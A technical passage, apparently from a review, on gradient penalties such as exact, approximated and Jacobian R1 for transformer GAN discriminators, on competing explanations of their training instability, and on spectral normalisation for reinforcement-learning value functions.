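Like the other gradient penalties, R1 requires differentiating through every operation of the backward pass that computes the input gradient. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) reported that three tools large transformers rely on did not support such second derivatives when they wrote: FlashAttention, gradient checkpointing and sharded training. FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks without storing the full table of attention weights, and its custom backward routine has no derivative of its own. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and sharded training splits a model's weights across many processors. Lin, Xia and colleagues concluded that the lack of support ruled out exact R1 for large transformers.

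### Replacing the gradient with noise

Their substitute, approximated R1, adds a little random noise to a real sample and penalises the change in its score:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,n}\big[(f(x) - f(x+\sigma n))^2\big]$$

Each entry of $n$ is an independent standard normal number, so $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $\sigma$ is small, the score is nearly linear over the distance that the noise moves the sample, and

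$$f(x+\sigma n) - f(x) \approx \sigma\, n^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_x f(x)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} g_i\, g_j\, \mathbb{E}[n_i n_j] = \sigma^2 \|g\|^2$$

because $\mathbb{E}[n_i n_j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. For a score $f(x) = 3x$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the average squared change is 0.09, which is $\sigma^2$ times the squared slope of 9. The penalty therefore puts a weight of about $\lambda\sigma^2$ on the squared gradient, where exact R1 puts $\gamma/2$. It needs only an extra forward pass on the noisy sample and an ordinary backward pass, so every memory-saving tool still works.

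The substitute differs from exact R1 in two ways. First, each noise vector measures the slope in only one random direction. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but for one sample its standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean. If the gradients in a batch have similar lengths, averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 18% of the mean for 64 samples and 1.5% for 9,000.

The other difference is that the approximation measures change over a short distance, whereas the exact gradient measures it at a point. This matters for self-attention, whose steepest regions can be very narrow. In the earlier example with tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the exact slope at the first token is 6,667, but its output can never exceed 100, so with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on that token, the approximated penalty is no larger than it would be for a slope of 1,000. Noise can also move a sample from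 a flat region into a nearby steep one that exact R1 would miss.

### An 8-billion-parameter discriminator

In adversarial post-training (APT), Lin, Xia and colleagues used approximated R1 to turn a diffusion model, which builds an image or video over many steps, into a generator that needs only one step. The generator and the discriminator are both transformers with 36 blocks and 8 billion parameters, and start from the pretrained diffusion model. The discriminator also has three extra attention layers, after blocks 16, 26 and 36. Each of these combines all the image or video tokens into one vector, and a final linear layer turns the three vectors into a score.

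The penalty was clearly necessary in the system trained by Lin, Xia and colleagues. When they trained without it, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced only blocks of colour. The loss stayed above zero when they used the penalty.

The gradient penalty was not sufficient, however. Adversarial training straight from the diffusion model also collapsed, so the researchers first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model's output in a single step. A diffusion model takes as input a number indicating how noisy its sample is. Setting this number to zero for the discriminator also made training collapse, probably because pretraining had taught the model nothing useful at that setting. Drawing the number at random solved the problem. For video, a batch size of 256 led to mode collapse, while 1,024 did not.

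The successful runs were also short. The image generator received 350 updates with batches of 9,062 images, and its quality began to decline after that. The video generator received 300 updates. APT is therefore good evidence that the penalty prevents early collapse, but little evidence about stability over hundreds of thousands of updates.

The strength of APT's penalty is uncertain because the paper's notation is ambiguous. It sets $\lambda = 100$, with $\sigma = 0.01$ for images and $\sigma = 0.1$ for video. The paper calls $\sigma$ a variance and uses it as one in the formula for the noise. The average squared change is then $\sigma\|g\|^2$, so the weight on the squared gradient is 1 for images and 10 for video. If the code instead treats $\sigma$ as a standard deviation, as is common, the weights are 0.01 and 1. For images, the equivalent R1 coefficient $\gamma$ is therefore either 2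 or 0.02, so anyone who copies the image settings could make the penalty 100 times too strong or too weak.

### Transformers that train from scratch

APT's discriminator starts from the diffusion model's trained weights, whereas GAT, the model in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trains both its generator and discriminator from random weights. GAT represents each 256-by-256 ImageNet photograph as a compressed 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. The largest GAT model has 602 million parameters in the generator and 468 million in the discriminator.

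GAT uses the relativistic loss with approximations of both R1 and R2, so it adds noise to real and generated samples alike. Its formula divides the squared change in the discriminator's output by $\sigma^2$, so the coefficient is the weight on the squared gradient. Generating images in one step, the largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through the training images. MeanFlow, a one-step model from another family, reached 3.43 after 240.

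The penalty is one of many precautions in GAT's training recipe. The discriminator normalises its queries and keys before comparing them (QK-normalisation), much as cosine attention does, and its LayerScale factors start at 0.1. Training also augments the images and adds a loss that pushes the discriminator's features on real images towards those of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. The main ablations in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* test the learning rate, the DINOv2 alignment loss and a method for supervising the generator's early layers, but not the penalty.

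The training schedule gives weak evidence that a stronger gradient penalty lowers the FID. The penalty had a weight of 0.1 for the first 40 epochs and 10 for the last 20, and the FID fell from 2.96 to 2.18 over those last 20. But longer training might have lowered it anyway, since the paper's training curve was still falling at epoch 40.

In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a plainer discriminator and varied the penalty strength. Their generator and discriminator are both lightly modified diffusion transformers (DiT), a standard architecture for diffusion models. The discriminator uses ordinary dot-product attention and computes its score from an added summary token. They used the relativistic loss with approximated R1 and R2 penalties, as GAT does. Computing the penalties on only a quarter of each batch did not reduce performance.

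They also added a loss for the generator that has nothing to do with the discriminator's slope. A GAN's loss asks for generated images that collectively resemble the data, but doesn't specify which noise vector should become which image. The generator can therefore keep changing this assignment as training proceeds. To discourage that, Lin, Yang and colleagues give the noise vector the same number of entries as the image, $d$, and penalise the distance between them:

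$$\lambda_{ot}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\tfrac{1}{d}\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big]$$

Among generators that match the data perfectly, this transport loss is lowest for the one that moves the noise least, and under standard assumptions that generator is unique.

The following table gives the FID after 20 epochs for different weights on the two terms. Each value is an average of two runs.

| Weight on R1 and R2 | No transport loss | $\lambda_{ot}=0.1$ | $\lambda_{ot}=0.2$ | $\lambda_{ot}=0.5$ |
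|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 178 | 60 | 70 | 178 |
| 0.25 | 175 | 55 | 54 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 74 | 58 | 62 |

Training diverged at every penalty weight without the transport loss. With a transport loss weight ($\lambda_{ot}$) of 0.1 or 0.2, every run made progress, and changing the penalty weight moved the FID by up to about 20 points. The best penalty weight depends on $\lambda_{ot}$. At $\lambda_{ot}=0.5$, only the strongest penalty gave a reasonable average, and the two runs with a penalty weight of 0.25 differed widely. The grid includes no runs without a penalty, so it shows how sensitive training is to the penalty's strength but not whether training needs a penalty.

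The final model reached an FID of 2.38 in one step, with help from a separate classifier that guided the generator towards the right class. The penalties did not always preserve the generator's training signal, and when progress stalled, Lin, Yang and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an earlier checkpoint. A gradient penalty evidently does not protect attention from every source of instability either. Ordinary attention worked in TF32, but QK-normalisation was critical for stability in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely.

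### When the discriminator gives many scores

R1 penalises the gradient of a single score per image, but ROAD's discriminator scores every token separately. The usual adaptation is to penalise the gradient of the average score, which Li and colleagues call pooled R1. They show that this penalty can be small even when individual scores have steep gradients.

Suppose that there are two scores, and that their gradients at some image are $g$ and $-g$. The average has gradient zero, so pooled R1 is zero however large $g$ is. Jacobian R1, which Li and colleagues propose instead, averages the squared gradients of the individual scores:

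$$\Big\|\frac{g + (-g)}{2}\Big\|^2 = 0, \qquad \frac{\|g\|^2 + \|{-g}\|^2}{2} = \|g\|^2$$

For any number of scores, Jacobian R1 equals pooled R1 plus the variance of the individual gradients around their average. Pooled R1 restricts only changes in the average score, which is one of the $n$ independent directions in which $n$ scores can change.

The generator can receive gradients that pooled R1 does not penalise, because the generator's loss weights low scores more heavily than high ones. Suppose the two scores are 2 and −1. The loss, averaged over both, has slopes of about −0.06 and −0.37 with respect to them. The gradients $g$ and $-g$ therefore no longer cancel, and the image receives a gradient of about $0.31g$. This gradient can be arbitrarily large if $g$ is, while the pooled penalty stays at zero.

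Taking a separate gradient for every score would need a lot of compute. ROAD instead gives each score a random sign, adds the signed scores, and penalises $1/n$ times the squared gradient norm of the sum. In the example, equal signs give zero and opposite signs give $\|2g\|^2/2 = 2\|g\|^2$. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is $\|g\|^2$, the correct value. This takes the same amount of compute as pooled R1. ROAD applies the penalty on every sixteenth discriminator update and multiplies it by 16 to compensate.

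Li and colleagues compared four penalties in the full system, with all three controls on the heads and regularly replaced mixing layers.

| Penalty | FID |
|---|---|
| Jacobian R1 | 11.03 |
| Pooled R1 | 12.08 |
| R1 on the encoder's features | 13.65 |
| Approximated R1 | 14.49 |

The version of the penalty that acts on features controls how steeply the scores change with the encoder's output, but not how steeply that output changes with the pixels. The generator's training signal depends on both, which is consistent with this version's weaker result.

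Approximated R1 came last, 2.41 points behind exact pooled R1. Noise in its estimate may be one reason. ROAD's diagnostic runs used batches of 32, where the error would be about 25% of the mean, compared with 1.5% for APT's image batches. Rounding may be another reason. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. If the discriminator outputs its score in this format and $\sigma$ is 0.01, a single rounding step adds about 0.6 to the squared change divided by $\sigma^2$. ROAD did not test either explanation directly.

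Jacobian R1 has a fairly consistent advantage. It also improved FID from 14.54 to 13.62 when the mixing layers stayed fixed, and every strength Li and colleagues tried beat their pooled baseline. But they compared these strengths with a single pooled result, so better tuning of the baseline might close some of the gap.

The gradient penalty plays almost the opposite role in ROAD to the one it plays in APT, because it improves training that other measures have already made possible. A plain transformer head collapsed even with pooled R1. Once the heads had their other controls and the mixing layers changed regularly, training could proceed without a gradient penalty, and adding one made the FID lower and steadier.

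### Exact R1 with a frozen backbone

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS lab, derives an exact alternative to approximated R1 that also avoids second derivatives through attention. It applies to discriminators that consist of a frozen pretrained network (the backbone) and a small trainable head. The lab uses it in a video model that generates interactive virtual worlds in real time.

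Write the score as $f(x) = h(B(x))$, where $B$ is the backbone and $h$ the head. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the backbone's output with respect to its input, and let $u$ be the gradient of the head's score with respect to the backbone's output. The input gradient and the penalty are then

$$g = A^{\top}u, \qquad \|g\|^2 = u^{\top}AA^{\top}u$$

Training the head changes $u$ but not $A$, because the backbone is frozen. If $\phi$ stands for the head's weights and $v = Ag$, the penalty's gradient is

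$$\nabla_\phi \|g\|^2 = 2\,\Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial \phi}\Big)^{\top} v = \nabla_\phi\big[\,2\,u^{\top}v\,\big]_{v\ \text{fixed}}$$

The method has three steps:

1. An ordinary backward pass through the head and the backbone gives $g$.
2. A forward pass through the backbone computes how its output changes when the input moves in the direction $g$, which gives $v$.
3. The algorithm holds $v$ fixed and differentiates $2u^{\top}v$ with respect to the head's weights. This involves second derivatives of the small head, but none of the backbone.

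A scalar example confirms the result. If the backbone computes $3x$ and the head multiplies its output by $w$, the score is $3wx$, the penalty is $9w^2$ and the penalty's derivative with respect to $w$ is $18w$. The method computes $u = w$, $g = 3w$ and $v = 9w$. Differentiating $2wv$ with respect to $w$, with $v$ fixed, gives $2v = 18w$, which matches the direct derivative.

*AgentGarten* compares 30-second videos from its complete training method with videos from an earlier method that has no discriminator. The complete method preserves natural textures, while the earlier one loses detail and develops repetitive patterns. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty or the benefit of computing it exactly.

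The method also can't be used with many of the discriminators above, because it requires a frozen backbone. The discriminators in GAT and the adversarial flow models are trained from scratch. Lin, Xia and colleagues could have kept APT's pretrained discriminator frozen, but they found that this produced visible artefacts and that training the whole network gave better images. The method could in principle apply to ROAD's discriminator, which has a frozen encoder.

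### Why did R1 fail in ViTGAN?

The systems that succeeded differ from ViTGAN in many ways, and none of these papers varies the differences one at a time. Comparing the systems can still rule out some simple explanations. In the table, "original" means the GAN loss with the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to counter vanishing gradients.

| System | Starting weights of the trained part | Loss | Penalty | Outcome |
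|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTGAN's R1 test | random | original | R1 | trained only with augmentation |
| ROAD, plain head | random, on a frozen encoder | original | pooled R1 | collapsed |
| APT | pretrained | original | approximated R1 | trained |
| GAT | random | relativistic | approximated R1 and R2 | trained |
| Adversarial flow, no transport loss | random | relativistic | approximated R1 and R2 | diverged |
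| Adversarial flow, with transport loss | random | relativistic | approximated R1 and R2 | trained |

The relativistic loss and R2 are neither necessary nor sufficient for stable training. APT trained without either, and the adversarial flow model diverged with both when it lacked the transport loss. That run also used compressed images, so compression isn't sufficient either.

Pretraining is not essential, since GAT trained from random weights. Its alignment loss draws on a pretrained encoder, but the smallest GAT kept improving without that loss. Its FID, computed on 5,000 images, fell from 51.4 after 10 epochs to 39.0 after 20. A pretrained encoder was also not enough for ROAD's plain head. In APT, unlike in ROAD, the discriminator's own attention layers were pretrained, which may have helped in a way that adding new layers to a frozen encoder does not.

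R1 worked on CIFAR-10 only with augmentation, so a lack of data probably contributed to ViTGAN's failure on that dataset, which has only 50,000 training images. A lack of data does not explain the results on bedroom photographs, where the plain ViT discriminator with R1 did far worse than on CIFAR-10 even though the collection has about three million images.

Another difference is the switch from exact to approximated R1. The approximation uses noise, which can reveal a sharp change in the discriminator's output near a sample, so in theory it might suit attention better than an exact gradient at a single point. ROAD's comparison suggests the opposite, although it used heads whose attention was already under control.

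Small initial residual branches fit the successes better. GAT's discriminator and ROAD's working heads start with small residual scales, and DiT, which the adversarial flow models use, multiplies each branch by a gate that starts at zero. All three discriminators therefore initially pass their tokens through almost unchanged, whereas an ordinary ViT adds the full output of every branch from the start. But the adversarial flow model diverged even with these gates, R1 and R2, so the combination is not sufficient to prevent divergence.

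The most informative comparison in the table is between GAT and the adversarial flow model without the transport loss. They use the same dataset, compressed image format, relativistic loss, two approximated gradient penalties and noise level of 0.01, and both were tested with a penalty weight of 0.1. GAT trained, but the other model diverged. GAT's discriminator has QK-normalisation and is trained on augmented images. Its generator receives extra supervision at its intermediate layers and starts from only 64 random numbers, compared with 4,096 in the adversarial flow model. Adding these features to the diverging model one by one would show which of them are necessary for a gradient penalty to stabilise training.

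## Is steepness the real cause of the instability?

Steepness is probably one cause of instability in transformer discriminators, but none of the experiments described so far isolates it. Most of the remedies also change something else. Spectral normalisation, for example, lowers the slope but can also make attention less selective. At least five other explanations for the instability have some experimental support.

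### Memorisation

A discriminator can score its training images highly by memorising them, without learning what distinguishes real images in general. Its score then gives the generator little useful direction.

A limit on the slope does not prevent this. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so two images that differ by 0.5 in every number are about 28 apart. A discriminator with Lipschitz constant 1 can give them scores that differ by up to 28, and scores of 5 and −5, which differ by only 10, already give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007.

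The main evidence for memorisation comes from comparing training with and without data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, *ViTGAN* reports that augmentation had a far larger effect on its own model than on the convolutional StyleGAN2. But Xu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *The Nuts and Bolts of Adopting Transformer in GANs*, found that augmentation had almost no effect on a different transformer discriminator trained on photographs of faces.

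| Discriminator | Images | FID without augmentation | FID with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTGAN | CIFAR-10 | 30.72 | 6.66 |
| StyleGAN2 | CIFAR-10 | 8.32 | 5.60 |
| Xu and colleagues' transformer | faces | 6.22 | 5.98 |
| StyleGAN2 | faces | 5.24 | 4.84 |

The ViTGAN discriminator in this comparison still needed augmentation, even with L2 attention and improved spectral normalisation. *ViTGAN* attributes the difference from StyleGAN2 to transformers' greater capacity to memorise, but doesn't report discriminator scores on held-out images, which would test this. Augmentation could also have helped by making the discriminator's score less sensitive to the changes that augmentation makes to an image.

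Xu and colleagues looked for memorisation directly. Their adaptive augmentation method measures overfitting and strengthens the augmentation in response. The measure approaches 1 when a discriminator memorises, but it stayed below 0.6, and the augmentation remained weak. Their discriminator starts with convolutional layers, and its attention layers compare tokens only within small windows, which may make memorising harder. They also did not test this discriminator on CIFAR-10, so the two results do not contradict each other.

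Memorisation therefore seems to be a serious problem for some transformer discriminators on small datasets, but it doesn't explain the plain ViT discriminator's failure on bedroom photographs.

### Attention entropy collapse

Another explanation concerns how widely each token spreads its attention. Entropy measures this spread. If $P_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, then

$$\text{Ent}(P_i) = -\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

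With 64 tokens, attention entropy is 4.16 when the attention weights are equal and 0 when all the weight is on one token. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that entropy fell close to zero when transformers became unstable. They saw this in image classification, translation and speech recognition, which have no adversary.

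They also proved a lower bound on the entropy. Suppose one token's query-key comparisons with all $n$ tokens form a vector of length at most $s$. Then

$$\text{Ent}(P_i) \ge \log\big(1+(n-1)\beta\big) + \frac{s\sqrt{n(n-1)}\,\beta}{1+(n-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-s\sqrt{n/(n-1)}}$$

The proof finds the vector of length $s$ that gives the lowest entropy. It has one large positive comparison, and the others are all equal and slightly negative. The gap between them is $s\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, so each of the other tokens gets $\beta$ times the weight of the favoured one. For 64 tokens, the lowest possible entropy is 4.14 when $s=1$, 1.80 when $s=5$ and 0.03 when $s=10$.

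The length $s$ is at most the spectral norm of $W_QW_K^{\top}$ times that of $XX^{\top}$, where $X$ holds the tokens. Standard attention also divides $s$ by $\sqrt{d_K}$. Spectral normalisation limits the first factor, so it could stabilise training by keeping attention spread out, even in a network with no finite Lipschitz constant.

The theorem does not guarantee this in a typical transformer, though. With layer-normalised tokens of width 384, normalised weights and $d_K=64$, a single comparison can reach 48, which makes the bound on the entropy practically zero. Spectral normalisation makes collapse less likely by shrinking the comparisons, but collapse can still happen if the tokens line up in certain ways.

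Zhai and colleagues proposed a looser version of spectral normalisation, σReparam, which multiplies each normalised matrix by a learned number $\gamma$:

$$\hat{W} = \gamma\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

Each $\gamma$ starts at 1 and can grow without limit, so σReparam gives no Lipschitz bound. It still made training much more stable. A standard ViT image classifier diverged in seven of eight tested combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start). With σReparam and no layer normalisation, all eight runs converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

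Plain spectral normalisation (SN) was also stable in this setting, but reached only 69.8%, compared with 81.9% for σReparam with the same type of optimiser and number of epochs. This resembles the slow training in ViTGAN's experiments with SN, and suggests that fixing every spectral norm at 1 can limit a transformer's performance even outside a GAN. Zhai and colleagues did not test σReparam in a GAN.

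One experiment tested whether low entropy causes instability by dividing all query-key scores by 0.1 partway through training, which makes attention much more selective. When the change was made at epoch 10, during warm-up, entropy in the first block fell sharply and training became unstable. When it was made at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but with lower accuracy.

This intervention changes the slope as well as the entropy. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that dividing the comparisons by a temperature $T$ can increase the sensitivity of the attention weights in proportion to $1/T$. Two tokens are enough to show how this works. The derivative of one token's weight with respect to the difference between their comparisons is $p(1-p)/T$, where $p$ is the weight:

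| Difference between comparisons | Slope at $T=1$ | Slope at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the temperature makes attention ten times steeper when the two tokens' scores are equal and over 400 times flatter when one score is clearly higher. A discriminator with collapsed attention could therefore have small gradients at most samples and very large ones at a few, in which case a gradient penalty would mostly measure the flat regions.

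Low attention entropy alone doesn't always destabilise training. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) describes models that trained normally with entropy near zero. Training crashed only when a few directions also came to dominate the product of the query and key matrices. Spectral normalisation only rescales a matrix, so it does not directly correct this imbalance. Zhai and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

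### Step size

A discriminator can also become unstable because each update changes its score too much. The slope the generator has just followed may then be out of date by the generator's next update. This problem gets worse with width, so *Scalable GANs with Transformers* proposes a rule for setting the learning rate.

The derivation uses one linear layer, $f(x) = w^{\top}x$, with $C$ inputs. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $g$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent gives $w' = w - \eta g x$, so the output for the same input changes by

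$$(w'-w)^{\top}x = -\eta g\,\|x\|^2 \approx -\eta g\,C$$

The last step holds because normalisation layers give each entry of $x$ a variance of about 1. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the width doubles the change in output. The rule cancels this growth by reducing the learning rate in proportion:

$$\eta = \eta_{base}\,\frac{C_{base}}{C}$$

GAT trains with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. For a single repeated sample, Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The output changes by $\eta\sum_i|x_i|$, or about $0.8\,\eta C$ for normally distributed inputs. This change is still proportional to the width $C$, but it no longer shrinks when $g$ does. At a learning rate of 0.0004, the output changes by about 0.12 per step at width 384 and 0.25 at width 768.

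Swapping the learning rates of the two smallest GAT models had very different effects. These FIDs use 5,000 generated images.

| Model | Width | Learning rate 0.0004 | Learning rate 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 384 | 22.08 | 26.41 |
| GAT-B | 768 | 56.72 | 15.61 |

The larger model diverged at the higher learning rate, whereas the smaller model only learned more slowly at the lower one. The 41-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because four shorter runs of GAT-S with different random seeds ranged only from 28.9 to 31.2. The approximated R1 and R2 penalties, QK-normalisation and augmentation were all in use and did not prevent the divergence.

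The linear layer shows why a slope limit may not help here. A Lipschitz constraint limits the layer's slope with respect to the input, $\|w\|$, but not its slope with respect to the weights, $\|x\|$. A discriminator's output can therefore change quickly after a weight update even if it changes slowly from one image to the next.

Adam also weakens the argument that a steep discriminator makes the generator's steps too large. If every gradient reaching the generator becomes ten times larger and stays so, Adam's running estimate of gradient size also grows tenfold, and the steps return to nearly their old size. A sudden rise in the discriminator's slope can still cause large steps until the estimate adjusts.

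Steepness could still explain the GAT result, because a high learning rate also lets the weights grow faster. Zhai and colleagues showed that when gradient noise is low, an Adam step on a square matrix of width $C$ has a spectral norm of at least about $\eta\sqrt{C}$. Wider attention layers can therefore take fewer steps to reach the large norms that allow entropy collapse. Consistent with this, *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) reports that lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly prevented entropy collapse. The GAT comparison didn't measure slope or entropy, so the larger model's divergence could have involved steepness or entropy collapse.

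Xu and colleagues found that the transformer blocks in their discriminator needed much smaller steps than the rest of the network. Their early designs diverged unless the whole discriminator trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, which made learning slow. They then raised the rate to 0.002 and multiplied the weights in the transformer blocks by 0.1 each time the network used them. With Adam, this reduces the effective step in those blocks to about 0.0002, while the convolutional layers keep the full rate. FID on faces fell from 14.10 to 8.95.

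### Residual connections that bypass attention

A transformer discriminator can also train badly because its attention layers contribute too little. Xu and colleagues measured this with a norm ratio. If a residual connection computes $x + h(x)$, where $h$ is an attention or feed-forward layer, the ratio is

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

At a ratio of 50, the layer changes its input by at most 2%. In their discriminator, the ratio was extremely high in the blocks that process the image at its finest resolution, 64-by-64 tokens. These blocks passed their input on almost unchanged, although fine detail should help distinguish real images from generated ones. The ratio fell only after the network reduced the resolution to 32-by-32.

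Their remedy was to put a learned linear map $W_s$ on the residual connection, so each block computes $W_s x + h(x)$. The network can then shrink the direct path and give more weight to the attention and feed-forward layers. The change lowered the ratio in the early blocks and sped up convergence. FID fell from 8.63 to 5.98 on FFHQ, the face dataset in the earlier table, and from 4.44 to 3.41 on CelebA, another face dataset. StyleGAN2's discriminator still did better, at 4.84 and 2.03.

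A tighter Lipschitz bound does not easily explain this improvement. The linear map changes the bound for a block from $1+\text{Lip}(h)$ to $\sigma(W_s)+\text{Lip}(h)$, which can be larger because the map's norm has no limit. The actual slope might still have fallen, but Xu and colleagues did not report it. The norm ratio is also an imperfect measure of how much a layer matters, because a small change to a token can have a large effect on the final score.

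Xu and colleagues measured the ratio in trained networks, at the checkpoint with the best FID. Their result may therefore not conflict with GAT and ROAD, although both deliberately make the attention and feed-forward branches small at the start. The scales on those branches are learned, so a branch that starts small can grow as it becomes useful. Measuring the ratio throughout training would show whether the branches grow.

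This explanation accounts better for slow learning and poor image quality than for divergence. Xu and colleagues had stabilised training with smaller steps in the transformer blocks before they changed the residual connections.

### Co-adaptation

Li and colleagues blame ROAD's late decline on co-adaptation, in which the generator and discriminator both adjust to one fixed random mixing of the encoder's features. Regularly redrawing the mixing prevented the decline but augmentation did not, so ordinary memorisation is a less likely cause.

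A random mixing matrix $M$ stretches some feature directions much more than others. Suppose $\delta$ is the difference between the features of generated and real images, and the generator reduces the difference that is visible after mixing, $\tfrac12\|M\delta\|^2$. In this simplified model,

$$\dot\delta = -M^{\top}M\delta, \qquad \delta_i(t) = e^{-\lambda_i^2 t}\,\delta_i(0)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how much $M$ stretches direction $i$. The generator takes 100 times as long to correct a direction that $M$ stretches a tenth as much. Li and colleagues estimate that, within one feature level, about 12% of directions have less than a tenth of the median stretch. With a fixed $M$, the same directions stay neglected for the whole run. A new $M$ neglects different ones.

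They tested this account on saved checkpoints by replacing $M$ with eight new random mixings. Real images scored about 5 points higher than generated ones on average under the original mixing, but the gap was about zero under the new ones. The gap would probably disappear in a healthy discriminator too, because its heads were trained only on features mixed by the original $M$.

In a second, more informative test, Li and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to separate real from generated images using the mixed features. From about step 2,500, the images were harder to separate under the original mixing than under new ones, especially with features from the encoder's shallower layers. The generator seems to have removed the differences that were easiest to detect under the original mixing and left others.

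In runs without a gradient penalty, redrawing the mixing every 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps always gave steadier training than keeping it fixed. This is good evidence that the fixed mixing contributes to the late decline, but not that co-adaptation is the reason. Each redraw also resets the gap between real and generated scores to about zero, which temporarily weakens the discriminator. Resetting the trainable heads on the same schedule, with the mixing fixed, would show whether this weakening alone is enough to steady training.

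ROAD's FID worsened late in training despite its Lipschitz controls. Li and colleagues did not track the slope during this decline, so it is unclear whether the controls kept it low.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment to separate these causes could begin with a discriminator that fails reliably, such as GAT-B at the higher learning rate. Researchers would save a checkpoint shortly before the failure, continue training from it under different conditions, and repeat this for several random seeds. In every run they would record:

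- the norm of the score's gradient with respect to the input, at real and generated samples and at slightly noisy copies of both, to catch narrow steep regions;
- the attention entropy in each layer, along with the singular values of $W_QW_K^{\top}$;
- the average change in score after each update, on a fixed set of images.

They would then change one of these quantities at a time and hold the other two as steady as possible.

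| Quantity to change | Method | Adjustment to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | multiply the final score by a constant | scale the discriminator's learning rate to keep the change in score per update the same |
| Attention entropy | change the temperature in the attention layers | rescale the score to restore the average slope, then adjust the learning rate |
| Change in score per update | change the discriminator's learning rate | correct any later drift in slope with the score multiplier and in entropy with the temperature |

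The adjustments would have to continue throughout each run because the three quantities affect one another as the weights change. Rescaling the score also changes how strongly the loss responds to each sample, so the slope test would need a second version that uses a gradient penalty instead of rescaling.

If steepness is the main cause, lowering the slope should prevent the failure even when entropy is low and the score changes quickly. If step size is the main cause, the run should still fail with a low slope, and a lower learning rate should prevent the failure even when the slope is high. Comparing scores on training and held-out images in the same runs would show whether memorisation begins before the failure. Recording the norm ratios, and redrawing any random mixing layers in some of the runs, would test the other two explanations.

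## Do the same remedies work for transformer value functions?

The same remedies work only partly for transformer value functions. Spectral normalisation (SN) has made larger value functions trainable, but in networks without attention. It did so at least partly by changing the optimiser's steps. For transformer value functions, the best-supported remedy is a loss that keeps attention spread out. In language models, value functions have mostly failed because their predictions were biased or too flat, and limiting their slope corrects neither problem.

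### Targets that depend on the network's own predictions

A discriminator trains on labels that are always correct, because its training algorithm knows which samples are real. A value function has no such labels. In Q-learning, it predicts $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_{\phi'}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

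Here $r$ is the reward for the action, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The target contains the network's own prediction for the next state, which is known as bootstrapping. The weights $\phi'$ are a copy that follows $\phi$ slowly, so the target doesn't jump at every update.

Bootstrapping passes errors from state to state, and the policy makes them worse by choosing actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose this choice adds 0.1 to the overestimate at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the overall overestimate $e$ settles where $e = 0.99(e + 0.1)$, which gives $e = 9.9$, about 100 times the error added at each step.

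A generator also exploits its discriminator's errors, but the discriminator's next update trains it on the resulting samples, labelled as generated. A value function gets a comparable correction only if the agent tries the overrated action and observes the outcome. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, so it never tries the action.

When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, many algorithms train the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly on the slope of $Q$:

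$$\nabla_\theta\, Q_\phi\big(s,\pi_\theta(s)\big) = \Big(\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}$$

This has the same form as the generator's gradient, so a steep value function can destabilise the policy just as a steep discriminator can destabilise a generator. But the ideal discriminator becomes flat once the generator matches the data, whereas the ideal value function is as steep as the task requires. In Pong, for example, a small difference in the paddle's position can decide whether the player loses the point.

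### Spectral normalisation in networks without attention

In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) used that example to explain why constraining every layer made their agents worse. Constraining only the second-to-last layer raised the median score of DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, from 119% to 178% of human performance on 54 Atari games. The score of C51, a stronger agent, rose from 182% to 248%, above the 227% reported for Rainbow, which adds several algorithmic improvements to C51.

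Smoothness explained little of the benefit of normalisation. The team trained 2,400 agents on simplified Atari games and recorded the steepest slope each one reached in play. Normalised networks were often no smoother than ordinary ones, and sometimes less smooth, yet scored higher. A carefully tuned gradient penalty usually hurt performance and at best made no difference.

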